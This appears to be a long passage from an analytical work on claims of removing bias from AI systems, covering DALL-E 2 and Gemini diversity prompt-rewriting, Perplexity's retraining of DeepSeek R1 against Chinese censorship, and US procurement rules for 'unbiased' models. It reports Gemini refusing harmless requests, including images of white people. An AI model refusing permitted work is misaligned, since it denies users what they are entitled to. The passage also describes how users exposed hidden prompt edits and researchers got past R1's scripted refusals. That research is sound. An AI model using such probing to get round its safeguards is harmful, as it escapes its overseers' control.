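In a post on DALL-E 2's training data, OpenAI wrote that its own filtering had created or amplified biases toward certain demographic groups. It set out to make the filtered model no more biased than an unfiltered one would have been. This is about as clear a case of removing bias as a developer can claim, because the baseline is the same model without the developer's filtering. OpenAI left the biases in the original images to be addressed later.

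In July, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL-E 2's pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". OpenAI applied it "at the system level" whenever a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. That could mean a rise from 2% to 24% or from 8% to 96%. The ratio also measures only variety, so a picture that was varied and wrong would have counted as a success.

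OpenAI did not say what the technique was. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts how Twitter user Andy Baio worked it out the same day. Baio entered the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells", and DALL-E 2 returned people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa" and "Asian". Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried a similar prompt and got a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". The likely explanation was that the system had added a word to the end of the prompt and DALL-E 2 had drawn it on the sign.

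An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed this to New Scientist, which reported it in *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022). If a prompt described a generic person, the system added a race and gender to it "with weights based on the world's population". So OpenAI had changed neither the training data nor the model's weights, and Offert and Phan wrote that the technique "did not fix the model but the user".

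Whether the new pictures were more accurate depends on the baseline, since the world's population differs from the population of firefighters. Offert and Phan criticize the old pictures but deny that the model had made a statistical error. They argue that it portrayed "with devastating accuracy" the whiteness that has dominated Western visual culture. The invented bank's data were likewise true records of an unequal history. OpenAI had removed a distortion if the pictures are compared with the world's people, but not if they are compared with the world's existing pictures.

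### Google's change to Gemini

In early February 2024, Google gave Gemini the ability to generate images of people, using a model called Imagen 2. About three weeks later, a senior vice president explained what had gone wrong (Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*). Google had tuned the feature to avoid problems seen in earlier image generators. It also wanted the feature to work for users worldwide, who probably would not want people of only one ethnicity when they asked for football players or someone walking a dog. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become "way more cautious" than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

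Raghavan gave no figures for how often Gemini went wrong or for any testing before launch. The word "tuned" could mean further training or written instructions, so it does not show where Google intervened.

Ars Technica wrote that Gemini "seems to do something similar" to OpenAI's technique, inserting terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" before the prompt reached the image model. Part of its evidence was a claim by someone on X to have talked Gemini into describing the process. Chatbots can invent such descriptions, though Ars Technica thought this one fitted what it knew of system prompts. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* stated the rewriting as fact. Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (2024) blamed fine-tuning and, in the next sentence, "software guardrails" on top of the model, although these are different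 places to intervene. Hidden additions to prompts are the most likely explanation of Gemini's behavior, but Raghavan did not confirm them, whereas OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI used them.

OpenAI and Google described their aims in similar terms. OpenAI referred to the world's population and Google to its users around the world, and both presented the change as a fix for a product that showed too narrow a range of people. Neither said it was promoting a value. The companies' framing therefore cannot explain much of the difference in what followed.

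### Objections to the errors and to the aim

Accounts differ on how the Gemini controversy began. Brown (2024), in the magazine *Reason*, traces it to the X account @EndWokeness, which posted Gemini's pictures of subjects such as America's Founding Fathers and Vikings. 9to5Google traces it to a post about prompts for Australian, American, British and German women, all of which had produced women with darker skin. The order matters a little because a picture of one Australian woman with dark skin cannot be false, as Jack Krawczyk of Google pointed out, unlike a picture of the Founding Fathers. If the second account is right, some people objected to the aim of adding diversity before anyone could point to an error.

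Krawczyk wrote that Google would fix the historical pictures but would keep showing a range of people for open-ended prompts.

Someone could consistently want more diversity in pictures of doctors and still object to a picture of a female pope. Platformer, for example, defended rewriting prompts for a global audience, but called it an obvious factual error for Gemini to answer a request for German soldiers of the 1930s without a single white one. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but that Google's staff had probably lacked the resources to solve it in time. Ars Technica quotes The Verge's objection that some of the pictures "were essentially erasing the history of race and gender discrimination".

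Others attacked the aim of adding diversity. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Google, posted a cartoon showing xAI on a path marked "Maximum truth-seeking" and Gemini and OpenAI on one marked "Woke Racist". Some X users said Google was purposely discriminating against white people. House Republicans shared a *New York Post* cover story on the images with the caption "Joe Biden's America".

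Many people made both objections at once. Frank Fleming, a writer for the satirical site Babylon Bee, kept asking Gemini for historical figures such as medieval knights, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google's Gemini AI was mocked for its revisionist history*. He was trying to get Gemini to show white people. The headline of Morris (2024), *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, combined the two objections in the phrase "'woke,' historically inaccurate depictions".

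A few writers rejected the way the debate was framed. Gilliard (2024), in *The Deeper Problem With Google's Racially Diverse Nazis*, asked whether there was any right way for Google to create fake images of Nazis. Phan, in *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, saw the outrage as paranoid and recalled James Damore's memo accusing Google of "reverse discrimination" in its diversity programs.

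Google paused Gemini's pictures of people on February 22. Five days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of Gemini's text and image responses had "offended our users and shown bias". Fortune (2024) reported this as an admission of "openly exhibiting favoritism toward ethnic minorities and people of color", although the memo did not mention race. In 2022 OpenAI had said it was trying to reduce "bias", and Pichai was now using the same word for the results of a similar effort.

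In June three Republican senators, Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and J.D. Vance, wrote to Pichai (Office of Senator Lummis, 2024). They asked whether Google had known of the problems before release and what decisions had led to images of "diverse" Founding Fathers. Most of the letter was about accuracy, and it covered Gemini's text answers too. But the senators also asked Google to commit to "prioritizing factual accuracy over ideological viewpoints", which presupposes that ideology caused the errors. The letter was a request for information and had no legal force. The incident later came up in litigation over Colorado's AI law.

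### How similar the corrections were

The two corrections had the same purpose, probably used the same mechanism, and may have shared the same flaw. OpenAI's announced rule applied to prompts that didn't specify race or gender. "A pope" specifies neither, so the rule, taken literally, would have produced female popes in 2022. The spokesperson's phrase "generic person" might have excluded popes, but nobody outside OpenAI could check, because the company declined to let New Scientist run its own tests. Ars Technica recalls only that the technique led to "some awkward generations at first".

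The clearest difference is that Gemini also refused some requests for images of white people. Semafor reported that it sometimes declined to depict them, and Platformer reported that it seemed to refuse every attempt to generate images of white men. Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one, and that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group. OpenAI's announced rule could not have caused such refusals, because it did not apply to prompts that named a race.

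The refusals are better evidence of unequal treatment than the missing white faces. Suppose a system picks the race in each picture in proportion to world population and counts 15% of people as white. A batch of four pictures will then contain nobody white about 52% of the time (0.85⁴). Across the four prompts about women, with four pictures each, the chance of no white woman is about 7% (0.85¹⁶). That is unlikely for any one user, but it is the sort of result people post. A reporter who tried "an American woman" got two white-looking women among the results, according to an article excerpted on downes.ca. The 15% is invented and Google did not publish any weights, so the arithmetic shows only that such batches can occur without a rule against white people.

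The reversal test from the hiring cases separates the two behaviors. A rule that varies the demographics of people whenever the prompt leaves them unspecified can be justified in the same way whichever group it helps. If a generator drew mostly Asian faces, the rule would add white ones. That justification does not cover a system that refuses requests for white people but accepts the same requests for other groups. The employment statutes do not apply because generating a picture is not an employment decision, but people angry about the refusals were making a recognizable anticlassification complaint.

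### Why the reactions differed

Most critics in 2022 thought OpenAI had removed too little bias. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told New Scientist that the change was "a sticking plaster" that left the culture behind the data as it was. Offert and Phan called it a quick fix for discomfort and possible commercial loss. In the NBC News article *No quick fix*, Traylor treated the episode as a sign of systemic problems in AI. These critics did not accuse OpenAI of adding an ideology, even though it was adding words to prompts.

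Concealment explains little. OpenAI hid its additions as well, and Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute criticized the secrecy at the time.

Scale looks like a more promising explanation. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reported that the company was admitting up to 1,000 new users a week in May 2022. Gemini was a product of one of the world's largest companies, and Ars Technica thought OpenAI's early missteps drew less attention because OpenAI was smaller.

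DALL-E 3 makes it less likely that audience size alone explains the difference in reactions. OpenAI added it to ChatGPT in 2023, when the chatbot already had a very large audience. Platformer's author noticed then that ChatGPT was editing prompts to add racial and gender diversity. The aim was the same as Gemini's, and the Gemini controversy was only months away, but OpenAI faced nothing comparable. Ars Technica's account suggests this was because OpenAI had refined its instructions to mostly avoid historical mistakes. This is one magazine's impression rather than a measurement, but it is the best evidence that the errors mattered more than the aim. Brookings notes that Meta's image generator also drew criticism for producing racially diverse Founding Fathers, which supports the same conclusion.

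Politics probably determined how people interpreted the errors. By 2024 Musk owned the platform where the pictures spread and had a rival product to sell, and it was a presidential election year. These conditions help explain why a historically inaccurate picture of a Viking led people to question Google's motives. The same conditions largely held for DALL-E 3, but its critics had no pictures of racially diverse Nazis to point to. The post about Australian and German women suggests that some people would have objected to Gemini even without the historical errors and the refusals, but their objections alone seem unlikely to have led to a pause, an apology and a letter from three senators.

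### Image generators since the pause

Google began letting Gemini generate pictures of people again in August 2024 with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users and in English. Google's announcement, *New in Gemini*, cited technical improvements, better evaluation sets and more adversarial testing. Google still did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any depictions of minors. The announcement did not mention diversity or historical accuracy. Google told users that "you remain in control of the creative process", which avoids any claim about how people should look when a prompt doesn't specify.

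Researchers meanwhile built tests for what OpenAI's 12-fold figure did not measure. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) compares the people in generated historical scenes with the known demographics of the real participants, so a diversity instruction can lower a model's score. It also proposes adding historical facts to the instructions before the model generates an image. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) measures errors in both directions, so a generator fails if it varies the sex of a pope or does not vary the sex of a doctor. Researchers also continue to study prompt rewriting. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) reports one intervention that cut a bias score from 0.60 to 0.32 for gender but only from 0.39 to 0.30 for race.

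By 2026 the products had changed again. In a guide for app developers, Google tells them to replace Imagen with its Gemini Nano Banana models, which can return text and pictures together. These models have less need for a chatbot to write prompts for a separate generator, the step where the 2024 correction was probably made. However, a neutral request still does not produce a neutral range of people, as the title of *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) indicates. The paper measures gender and skin-tone bias in Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 when the user specifies neither.

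## Retraining DeepSeek R1 to answer questions censored in China

In February 2025 Perplexity, a San Francisco company that runs an AI search service, published R1 1776, named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Perplexity made it by further training DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for anyone to download a month earlier. This changed the model's weights, whereas OpenAI's correction to DALL-E 2 only edited the user's request. On the download page, *R1 1776*, Perplexity says its aim was "to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship" and calls the new model's information "unbiased, accurate, and factual".

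Describing the retraining as the removal of censorship is unusually well supported, because the Chinese state openly requires AI developers to control political content. But Perplexity removed the censorship by training R1 on answers the company had chosen, and most of the disagreement about R1 1776 concerns what that training added.

### How R1 answered before the retraining

For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but that three American models did not treat as unsafe. R1 refused outright to answer 2.7% of them. For the other 97.3%, it skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock passage favorable to China. For example, when asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China "since ancient times" and that reunification was certain.

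When the team translated the questions, R1 censored nearly all of the Chinese versions, 81% of the Korean ones and 61% of the Farsi ones. But it showed no sign of censorship when summarizing or translating articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, so the training seems to have targeted direct questions. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) documents an additional filter in DeepSeek's own online service that replaced some answers with the error message "Content Exists Risk". Companies that download the weights don't get that filter.

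Two of the team's findings suggest that R1 already had the knowledge to answer the questions, even though it responded with stock passages. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored only about 13% of the same questions. With a workaround, the researchers also got the unmodified R1 to answer 97.86% of them in full.

They also showed that installing such a script takes little training. They trained a different model on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan, and it then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Perplexity's method was broadly the same, but with different answers.

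### The values China requires

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to "adhere to the core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. Colville, Yang and colleagues write in *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, that a company must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the Chinese public. The filing includes the company's guidelines for vetting data, its test questions and at least 10,000 sensitive keywords.

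A 2025 standard lists 31 criteria for a model's outputs. Its sample test questions include one about using social media to promote democratization in Taiwan, which it classifies under separatism and undermining national unity. The *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* covers training data, the model itself and the safety measures around it, which is almost every point where a developer can intervene.

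A regulator with rules like these has little need to describe a correction as a removal. The Measures name the values and require companies to uphold them, so anyone can read the standard for Chinese models. They also use the language of accuracy, though Colville and colleagues note that the Party decides what counts as "accurate" and "reliable". The Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they did not apply to Perplexity's retraining of R1 in San Francisco.

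### What Perplexity added

According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts identified around 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity then built a classifier to recognize text about those topics in several languages and used it to select 40,000 prompts. After discarding prompts that contained personal information, Perplexity produced an answer to each remaining one, with step-by-step reasoning in R1's usual manner, and trained R1 on the prompts and answers.

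Perplexity said that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of its biggest challenges. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* points out that the company has not disclosed where it got them. Anyone can download the finished weights, but outsiders cannot read the answers used to train them. On this one point, the Chinese rules are more open than the American correction because they state what the model is supposed to favor.

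Perplexity tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges estimated how likely the model was to evade a question or give an "overly sanitized" response. This measured censorship but didn't establish that the answers were true. OpenAI's 12-fold figure for DALL-E 2 had a similar limitation. The evidence that retraining preserved the model's general ability also comes from Perplexity, which reported that R1 1776 did as well as R1 on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks.

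### Independent tests

On March 4, 2025, China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, published an early outside test of the free version of R1 1776. The model handled most contentious topics with more nuance than R1 in English, but its answers in Chinese were largely unchanged. It still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China, and on human rights abuses in Xinjiang it said that the Chinese government had done an excellent job.

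Part of the explanation may be that the model was compressed, meaning that each weight was stored less precisely to make the model cheaper to run. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested full and compressed versions of a smaller, 70-billion-parameter R1 1776. The compressed version refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, including Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system. The full version refused none of them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's paid interface for developers had been running a compressed version, and Perplexity had fixed this by April 8. If the free version was compressed too, that could account for some of what the China Media Project saw in March, but probably not all of it, since the compressed model refused in English as well as Chinese.

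Surprisingly, rounding off the weights brought censorship back, most likely because Perplexity's training had masked R1's old behavior without erasing it. If so, "removal" describes the change in the full-precision model's outputs better than it describes what happened inside the model.

Naseh and colleagues ran all of their 10,030 English questions through Perplexity's interface and found no censored answers. To check accuracy, they asked two OpenAI models whether R1 1776's answers to 600 of the questions were more factual than those the original R1 gave under their workaround. GPT-4.1 preferred the original R1's answers in 58% of cases and o3 in 62.5%. In one example, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a pro-democracy manifesto. GPT-4.1 judged both claims false: Qin's activism began in the late 1970s,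 and Qin signed the manifesto but did not write it. Perplexity's own evaluation would have passed this answer because it does not evade the question.

An AI judge's preference is weaker evidence than a human fact-check, and a single example cannot show that the errors lean in one political direction. Still, the result undercuts the claim that the new model was accurate because it was uncensored. The team also had GPT-4.1 judge which model's answers were closer to those of o3-mini-high, another OpenAI model, which they treated as relatively unbiased on China. The original R1 was closer in about 70% of cases, though that comparison depends on how neutral o3-mini-high is.

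### Political content across Chinese and American models

In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The absolute rates were lower than that ratio might suggest. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that in one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 followed misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. The center also had a stake in the result, since NIST's announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

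NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, used a larger set of questions and found that this model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers capability and cost and gives no political score.

Matched questions better separate political censorship from general caution about grim subjects. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) pairs 32 questions on topics sensitive in China with Western parallels, such as Tiananmen with the Kent State shootings and Xinjiang with the American internment of people of Japanese descent. For 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored only the Chinese question. Testing several models makes this result more likely for any given pair, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash answered all 64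 questions neutrally.

Party messaging also appears in answers to questions unrelated to China. CEIAS, a Central European think tank, asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition movements and minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to Party messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. A list of 300 topics censored in China would probably miss many of these cases.

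American models are also an imperfect baseline. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a study in *Nature* that put the same political questions to American models in Chinese and English. Raters found the Chinese answer more favorable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The difference probably comes from training data, since Chinese state media makes up part of the Chinese text online, and OpenAI and Anthropic need not have intended it. A developer who treats an American model's answers as the neutral standard may therefore reintroduce some of the same content, at least when working in Chinese.

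### Removing the censorship without supplying new answers

Perplexity's critics might wish that it had only removed the censorship, without teaching R1 new answers. Some developers tried this by releasing versions of R1 altered to stop it from refusing. In a second article, China Media Project (2025) found that an "uncensored" R1 still repeated the line about Taiwan and ancient times. That makes sense given that only 2.7% of the censored answers in *R1dacted* were refusals. Stopping refusals may let the model answer, but a developer who removes a scripted answer still has to decide what should replace it.

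Another approach is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's outputs and hopes that its political bias does not carry over. In July 2026 the American company CTGT reported success with DeepSeek V4 Flash (Albergotti, 2026, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*). The DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the model trained on its outputs answered that evidence showed "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested 152 pairs of prompts but only one pair of models.

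Earlier evidence conflicts on whether distilled models keep R1's censorship. Naseh and colleagues found almost none in six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, but Rager and colleagues found that one of the six refused a wide range of Chinese political topics. Bespoke-Stratos-32B, which a California company trained on R1's outputs, also gave the China Media Project an answer calling Taiwan an integral part of Chinese territory. Even when distillation removes the censorship, the new model's picture of China most likely comes from the model the developer started with.

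### Removal or replacement

Perplexity's case that it removed censorship is strongest on documented events, where it can fairly say that it restored suppressed information. Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and a model that refuses to discuss the killings is withholding a fact. The censorship also comes from published rules, so Perplexity did not have to infer a distortion from a statistical pattern, as the invented bank did. R1 itself could give fuller answers when researchers got past its scripted responses.

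Taiwan's status is a harder case because it involves both fact and a dispute over sovereignty. Taiwan elects its own government, which Beijing does not control, but whether the island rightfully belongs to China is disputed, and R1's stock passage sided with Beijing. A corrected answer could describe the dispute without taking a side, or it could replace R1's verdict with a different one by declaring Taiwan an independent country. Both answers would score well on a test for evasion. Because Perplexity kept its training answers private, outsiders can judge those training answers only by what the model now produces.

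Critics can also point to how Perplexity chose its topics. It looked for subjects that China censors and did not look for bias in favor of any other government, much like the employer who checked only for test questions that hurt Group B. Perplexity has a reasonable reply: R1's known censorship concerned China, and no comparable rule obliged DeepSeek to protect anyone else. That justifies the choice of topics, and it supports the modest claim that Perplexity removed a particular kind of censorship. The larger claim on the download page, that the result is "unbiased", would need a wider search and a stated baseline, and Perplexity supplied neither. (A later section takes up the general test of when a removal is real.)

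### How people received it

Technology publications mostly adopted Perplexity's framing, using "removes Chinese censorship" in one headline and "uncensored" in another. The model was popular for its size, and its download page at one point showed about 57,000 downloads in a month.

The China Media Project accepted Perplexity's aim but complained that the company had not achieved it. It was harsher on Nvidia, which offered R1 to businesses with no sign of retraining and warned customers only of "societal biases" from text collected on the internet. The group called this warning misleading because it made a state requirement sound like an accidental result of the data.

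Other critics framed the retraining as adding bias. In *Sad to see global research being torn apart because of political stance*, a thread on the model's discussion page, Charleyxiao accused Perplexity of "imposing a Western-centric narrative", but said DeepSeek was not an example of unbiased research either. *DeepSeek and R1-1776, Censorship as the New Currency* (2025), a blog post that shares some of the thread's wording, says R1 1776 "replaces one form of censorship with another". In another thread, *Ethical issue(s)*, hsiChern reported the model as "full of bias" and got the reply "just like you".

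Both framings appear in Cat's thread on the forum site Lemmy, *Perplexity open sources R1 1776, a version of the DeepSeek R1 model*. One user asked whether Perplexity had also removed American censorship and propaganda, and another answered, "I believe this is what was added". A third wondered why a Chinese-made AI would contain American propaganda in the first place. These few comments are weak evidence of general opinion. None of the three users could have checked, since the answers Perplexity trained on were not public.

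## The US government's rule for buying neutral language models

Perplexity could call R1 1776 "unbiased" without having to prove it to anyone. Five months later, the US government made the same word a condition for selling it language models. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register (2025) printed as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells agency heads to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order applies only to government purchases. (A later section covers Executive Order 14365 and the Federal Trade Commission's proposal, which concern the private market.)

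The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Few people object to this aim. The neutrality principle is harder to interpret.

### What the neutrality principle forbids

Under the first sentence of the principle, a model must be neutral and nonpartisan and must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Under the second, developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the model's answers unless the user asks for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

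The word "intentionally" narrows the second sentence. If American models favor Beijing in their Chinese answers only because of their training text, no developer has broken that sentence. The first sentence does not mention intent, though "manipulate" suggests it.

The exception covers two situations. If a user asks for a campaign speech, the model may write a partisan one. A developer may also encode a judgment that the user can readily see. The order told the budget office to let vendors satisfy the principle's requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments" by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. That makes the second sentence look more like a labeling rule than a ban, and a published value specification document could help a vendor comply. (What developers put in these documents comes later.)

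It is unclear how far disclosure protects a vendor, because the exception for disclosed judgments applies only to the rule's second sentence. A vendor might publish an instruction to mention systemic racism whenever a user asks about income gaps. That would disclose the judgment, but an agency could still say that the product favors a "dogma" under the first sentence.

### Disclosures, deadlines and breach

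The Office of Management and Budget issued its guidance on December 11, 2025, three weeks late. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (memorandum M-26-04), by the office's director, Russell Vought (2025), requires agencies to write the principles into every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, into existing ones. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give employees a way to report outputs that violate the principles. National security systems are exempt, and the memorandum expires after two years unless the director decides otherwise.

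Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a "card" summarizing the model, the system or its data
- guides for users
- a channel for complaints about outputs that violate the principles

Large developers already publish most of this. An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it, for example when the public will use the model. This can include system prompts, the types of output that filters block, bias test results, and any changes made to comply with another government's rules. The last item would cover the Chinese requirements behind R1's censorship. Vought advised agencies to avoid demanding model weights where possible.

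An agency can therefore buy a model without seeing its system prompt. Even if the vendor gives the agency the prompt, the employee using the model may not see it, and the order's exception depends on what the end user can see. Vought did not explain whether disclosure to the agency is enough to meet the exception.

Agencies are supposed to make the requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a problem they have identified. A single slanted answer does not end the contract. Under the order, the vendor first gets a reasonable period to fix the problem, and if the agency then terminates, the vendor pays the cost of decommissioning the system. The agency makes the initial decision about whether a correction is needed.

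### Diversity as a distortion

The order begins with a removal framing, saying that Americans need reliable outputs and that "ideological biases or social agendas" built into models can distort them. It then defines DEI in AI to include suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating "racial or sexual representation" in outputs, incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and discriminating by race or sex.

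Anyone would call falsifying facts a distortion, but the second item is much broader. It covers both a picture of a female pope and a varied set of pictures of doctors, and some of Gemini's critics objected to the pope but accepted the doctors. The order cites the Gemini episode without naming Google. It attributes the pictures to a model "trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy", whereas Google had attributed them to a tuning mistake.

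The third item classifies ideas as distortions regardless of whether they are accurate in a given case. Whether unconscious bias affects hiring, for example, is partly a question for research, and a truthful answer might have to use the concept. The order also treats "neutral" as needing no definition. A developer can write an instruction to vary the people in pictures or an instruction to be neutral as a single sentence in a system prompt, yet the order treats only the instruction about pictures as an added ideology and presents neutrality as the state of a model before anyone adds anything.

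A defender can reply that the two instructions differ, because telling a model to withhold its verdict leaves users free to reach their own, whereas telling it that racism is systemic gives them a conclusion. This reply has some merit, but a developer still has to decide which questions the model should withhold a verdict on.

### A prompt that asks for both sides

Suppose a vendor sells the Department of Energy a chatbot whose system prompt includes the sentence "On disputed policies, give the best case for both sides and recommend neither." An employee asks whether the government should subsidize new nuclear plants. The model writes one paragraph for each side and never makes a recommendation, whereas it recommends subsidies in 70 of 100 trials when the sentence is removed.

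The vendor can say that it removed a bias, and on this question it has evidence. But it also had to decide that the policy is disputed, because a two-sided answer to a factual question, such as whether a nuclear reactor burns fossil fuel, would violate the truth-seeking principle. The vendor then chose to present only two sides. Some opponents of subsidies would prefer a carbon tax and others want no nuclear plants at all, so the model has to merge these views or drop one. And if nearly all studies of construction costs pointed the same way, giving each side equal space would misrepresent the research, even if every sentence were true.

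Intent is easy to establish under the order's second sentence because the vendor wrote the instruction on purpose. Whether the instruction encodes an "ideological judgment" is debatable. The employee asked for a recommendation and did not prompt any such judgment. If an agency decided that the instruction did encode one, the vendor would have to show that users could readily see it, so a cautious vendor would publish the prompt.

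Vought suggests testing models with prompt pairs, which are matching requests from opposite political sides, and comparing the answers. A tester might ask this model for a case for subsidies and then a case against them. The result could be misleading, because a model that recommends subsidies 70 times out of 100 may still write both cases equally well. The test would also not detect an answer that gives each side a paragraph when the evidence strongly favors one.

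### How agencies have applied the rule

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, includes a full contract clause. It came out on May 8, eight weeks after the deadline. Under the clause, a model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless a user explicitly asks for a perspective. The vendor must test for bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and describe its system prompts on request. If the vendor doesn't fix a violation within a set period, the department may withhold payment, suspend functions, record the failure in the vendor's performance history or terminate the contract.

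This clause is stricter than the order in two ways. Its ban on systematically favoring a viewpoint does not depend on intent, so the model that recommends subsidies 70 times out of 100 would probably violate it even if the lean came from the training data. The clause also omits the exception for judgments that users can readily see, so a vendor could not excuse a slanted prompt by publishing it. To comply, a vendor whose model leans by accident would have to add something to correct it, and the both-sides sentence is one of the easiest options.

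The same clause requires tests for demographic bias, and vendors must fix what the government identifies. A vendor that responded by changing how a model portrays racial groups might be doing what the order calls manipulating representation.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, changed its position several times. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March and again named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as a dogma. Vought's memorandum had left out the words "such as DEI" when restating the neutrality principle, and Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) noted that "woke" appeared in the memorandum only in the order's title. GSA's draft also dropped the exception for judgments that users prompt or can see, and let the government test models against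 benchmarks that it did not have to disclose.

GSA published a second draft in June. A law firm's alert, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), says the draft removed the reference to DEI and required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before a vendor owed decommissioning costs. But the draft extended the neutrality duty to judgments introduced through training data selection, fine-tuning, reference documents and system prompts. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) says the contractor who sets up a model for an agency often writes its system prompt, and advises such contractors to review theirs.

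After receiving more than 75 comments, GSA mostly abandoned the principles. The clause it issued in the fall drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A contractor must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" when users want facts or analysis. Decommissioning costs may not exceed 25% of the affected order's value. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and a formal rulemaking is to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

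Under this version, the both-sides sentence seems acceptable as long as it doesn't apply when the evidence is lopsided. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. If an employee asked only for the arguments in favor of subsidies, the arguments against them might count as such content. Contractors must still supply documents tied to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, even though the clause no longer lists those principles.

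Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change. She said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that it reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". A GSA spokesperson gave a more general explanation, saying the agency had clarified definitions and made the clause more commercially workable. The executive order has not changed, so agencies still have to buy models that follow the principles.

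### The government's case

The order relies on the difference between regulating models and buying them. A customer may choose its tools, and a vendor that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate private models but has an "obligation" not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. FedScoop's *Vetting of ideological bias in AI models in new Trump plan* quotes a White House official who gave reporters a similar account, saying vendors would have to meet "a standard of truthfulness".

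The government also has a reason for caution that most customers lack. Its employees serve supporters of every party. If a chatbot introduces its developer's politics into a draft regulation or a benefits letter, the employee may not notice, and no elected official will have chosen those politics. A defender of the rule quoted in NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump’s Proposed ‘Woke’ AI Ban* worried about receiving information that someone had "contextualized" to lead to a particular conclusion.

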